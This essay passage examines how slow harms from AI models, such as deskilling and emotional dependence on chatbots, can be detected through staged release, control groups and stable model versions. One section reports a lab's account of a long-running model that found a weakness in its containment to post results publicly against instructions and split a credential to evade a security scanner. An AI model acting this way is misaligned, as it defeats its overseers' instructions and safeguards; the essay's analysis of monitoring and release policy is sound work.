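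Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has more time than the release dates suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI affects the world when people adopt it, not when engineers improve it, and that adoption takes decades. The productivity benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If doctors adopt AI assistants equally slowly, few will have used them by the time the evidence arrives, and researchers will be able to compare those few with many doctors who haven't.

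But work hours are a poor guide to harms outside work. Someone can become dependent on a companion chatbot in the evenings without affecting that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that adoption could outpace regulators, though they had seen no example in high-stakes tasks. They contrast transport, where investigators can usually trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where research on harm remains inconclusive and regulators have been slow to act. Deskilling and loneliness look more like the social media case.

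In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) uses an economic model to study when early release is worth the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman had earlier assumed that evidence of harm accumulates over time whether or not anyone uses AI, an assumption that favours delay. Gans instead assumes that harm can be seen only when people use AI, and that the chance of noticing it rises with the share of people who adopt it.

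The model has two periods. In each, full adoption brings a benefit *b*. There is also a probability *μ* that AI does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. After one period of full adoption, the planner knows whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is. With *δ* as the weight on the second period, the expected value of early release is

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 3, *μ* is 40% and *δ* is 0.9. The first period brings an expected loss of 0.2, since 1 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.2. The second brings an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54, because the planner continues only if AI has proved harmless. The total is +0.34, so release is worthwhile even though the first period alone would not justify it. Release is worthwhile whenever *μ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), or about 49% here. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in this denominator, but the expected value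 used above, which is also in the draft, gives a plus sign.

The answer changes if nobody can reverse the release. A harmful AI then keeps doing damage in the second period, which brings an expected loss of 0.18 instead of a gain, and the total is −0.38. In this model, the total is the same if the company could withdraw the AI but the harm takes more than one period to show, and the company keeps the AI in release in the meantime.

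In Gans's model, a partial release is sometimes best. On the same figures, if the chance of harm is 30% and the release is irreversible, it is best to start with about 59% of users. This gives the planner a fair chance of noticing a harm without committing everyone to it.

For a slow harm, however, adding users stops helping once a study is large enough to detect it, because more users don't shorten the time the harm takes to appear. So if the reason for release is to learn, the argument supports giving the model to some people for long enough to see the harm, rather than to everyone at once. But Gans points out that small tests can miss effects that appear only when a technology is widespread. A change in norms is one example, and to study it a company might have to give the model to whole schools or hospitals.

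A company learns nothing from releasing a model if nobody notices what goes wrong. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), an essay mainly about catastrophic risks from AI, uses leaded petrol as an example. It made engines run more smoothly, but only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm to people. Wentworth also imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages. The developers stop the software from reporting its failures, so the number falls but customers have just as many problems.

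He sees the same danger in training AI on human ratings, which removes only the faults that people notice. Dependence on a companion chatbot could be a fault they miss, since a dependent user may rate the chatbot very highly. But some slow harms can still be detected. A hospital can see whether its doctors' accuracy is falling if it tests them without AI. Leaded petrol is also a weaker example than it seems, because doctors warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s, soon after the fuel went on sale, and much of the delay came from not acting on those warnings.

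*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that society should get better at limiting harm from AI already in use, because as training becomes cheaper, more organisations can build powerful models and each release becomes harder to control. The paper uses "adaptation" to mean deliberate protection, not the changes in users that cause the harms discussed here. It describes three types of measure, which avoid a harmful use, defend against its first effects or remedy the consequences. At the clinic, managers could require doctors to read the notes first for high-risk patients, have a second doctor check some diagnoses, and call patients back if they discover a run of mistakes.

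The clinic can take such measures without knowing which version of the assistant caused the problem, or even whether the assistant caused it. A second doctor can catch a missed diagnosis either way. But the clinic may spend money guarding against a harm that never occurs. Evidence doesn't guarantee prompt action. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

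### Do slow harms leave time for repair?

One objection to worrying about the wait is that a harm that is slow to appear also builds up slowly. If it takes six months to become noticeable, it can't have done much damage after two months, and the company may be able to fix it before it becomes serious.

This underestimates how much damage can build up before anyone looks. Suppose doctors lose one percentage point of unaided accuracy a month for six months and then get no worse. Their average loss is three points over the first six months and six points over the next three. By the time the evidence arrives in month nine, each doctor has accumulated (6 × 3) + (3 × 6) = 36 point-months of lost accuracy. A fault that lowered accuracy by six points on the first day, but that the clinic found and fixed within a month, would cause a loss of at most six point-months.

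The objection is stronger if the loss matters only when the assistant is offline, or if doctors recover as soon as they learn about the loss. Doing slightly worse work on a few days a year, for six months, might be acceptable in exchange for better diagnoses the rest of the time.

A harm that takes months to appear in each person can still affect many people at about the same time. Gans notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Suppose a companion chatbot grew as quickly, and one in a thousand users became emotionally dependent after six months. About 100,000 people would become dependent within two months of one another. If the company had first released the chatbot to 100,000 people, about 100 would have become dependent. The harm would still have taken six months to appear, but the company could have found it before another 99,900 people were affected.

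Whether there is time for repair also depends on what repair involves. A company can withdraw a model in an afternoon, but that doesn't undo the model's effects on its users. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people worked first with a biased AI and then alone. When working alone, they kept making the AI's mistake and extended it to new cases, although they were slightly more accurate on some others. Lost skills can also become harder to restore. If a hospital stops teaching a skill and the doctors who know it retire, there may be nobody left at the hospital to teach it.

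Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. The Keep4o movement suggests that losing a model would be more than an inconvenience for some people. The longer a company waits to withdraw a product that people depend on, the more people the withdrawal may hurt.

### Faults that appeared within hours

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited release worked well. OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work on a problem for very long periods, and monitored its use. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to contain it, then posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. On another occasion, it split a login credential in two to get past a security scanner.

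OpenAI's existing tests had missed these faults. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account in July 2026.

OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That conclusion is fair for faults like these. They appeared within hours, and a log showed what the model had done, so OpenAI could identify the cause without a comparison group. Engineers could also replay the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. But a log would not show whether the staff who used the model were becoming worse at their jobs, and engineers could not replay six months of their work with new safeguards.

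Even in this case, the pause did not undo everything. The results posted on GitHub were for a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Little harm resulted because the training method was useful, but a harmful method could have spread just as fast.

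### Ways to learn sooner or expose fewer people

The table compares five ways companies and their customers can find slow harms sooner or limit how many people those harms affect.

| Response | Main cost | What researchers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release in random order | Later groups wait for the benefits | How effects develop, until the last group starts |
| Long-term unexposed group | Its members go without the tool for a year or more | The combined effect of every version so far |
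| Stable model version | Computing capacity for an older model | Whether that version caused a change |
| Regular unassisted practice | Time, and worse results on some cases | Whether unaided performance is falling |
| Slower release interval | Everyone waits for improvements and fixes | Nothing, unless someone runs a study |

Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to prepare. It also provides a comparison group, but only if the last group waits longer than the harm takes to appear. The order should also be random, because if the most eager clinics go first, any difference between early and late groups may come from the doctors rather than the assistant.

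A long-term unexposed group can stay in place while the product changes. Facebook kept some users almost free of ads for up to nine years, through many changes to the site. An AI company could do the same with a small share of its customers and compare them with everyone else each year. The comparison would show whether the whole series of versions had left people better or worse off, but not which version caused any harm. The main difficulty is that people in the unexposed group can use AI anyway, as many in the control group did in Anthropic's trial with social scientists.

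To find out which version is responsible, researchers need to keep some people on one model. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing studies. It gives at least 60 days' notice. If a model stays available for a year, a nine-month study can finish as long as it starts within three months of release. But Pandora's listeners took 12 to 15 months to settle, so in a similar study of a chatbot, the model might be retired before the study ends.

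Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes the retirement of old models to the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available. Keeping one available to a few thousand study participants should be much cheaper. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep, for work that others must be able to reproduce. That solves the problem of access, but participants would be using a different product from the one most of the public uses.

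Regular practice without AI might both reveal and prevent a loss of skill. The long-exposed doctors in the earlier example scored ten points lower without the assistant, so working unaided on one patient in ten would mean one fewer correct diagnosis per hundred patients. The clinic could avoid these errors by testing the doctors on old cases instead, though they may try harder in a test than in routine work.

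However, practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided, so if they got worse because they were making less effort, more practice of the same kind would not have helped. A clinic might do better to tell doctors their unaided results each month, so they notice if they are getting worse.

The crudest response is to slow down releases. In the example, a company would need to wait at least nine months between models to have the evidence before releasing the next one. Releasing every four months instead of every two would only reduce the number of successors released before the evidence arrived from four to two. If engineers kept improving the model at the same rate, a nine-month gap would also combine more than four ordinary steps into one, which is the kind of jump that OpenAI wants to avoid. Gans points out that a policy of delay also needs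 to ensure that the required learning takes place.

A company could instead slow down only the changes most likely to affect people, such as a new personality, a longer memory or a button that makes accepting an answer easier, and keep fixing errors and security flaws at full speed. This would not work perfectly, because people have less reason to check a model that makes fewer errors, but it would have much smaller downsides than delaying everything.

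A combination will often be best. The clinic's supplier could give the assistant to a random half of its clinics in January, keep the January version unchanged in some of them, and test doctors in both halves on old cases every month. If the harm took six months to appear and three to analyse, the supplier would find out in October. Clinics that joined in July would have had three months of exposure by then instead of nine. Making them wait until October would spare them the harm, but their patients would go another three months without the assistant's help.
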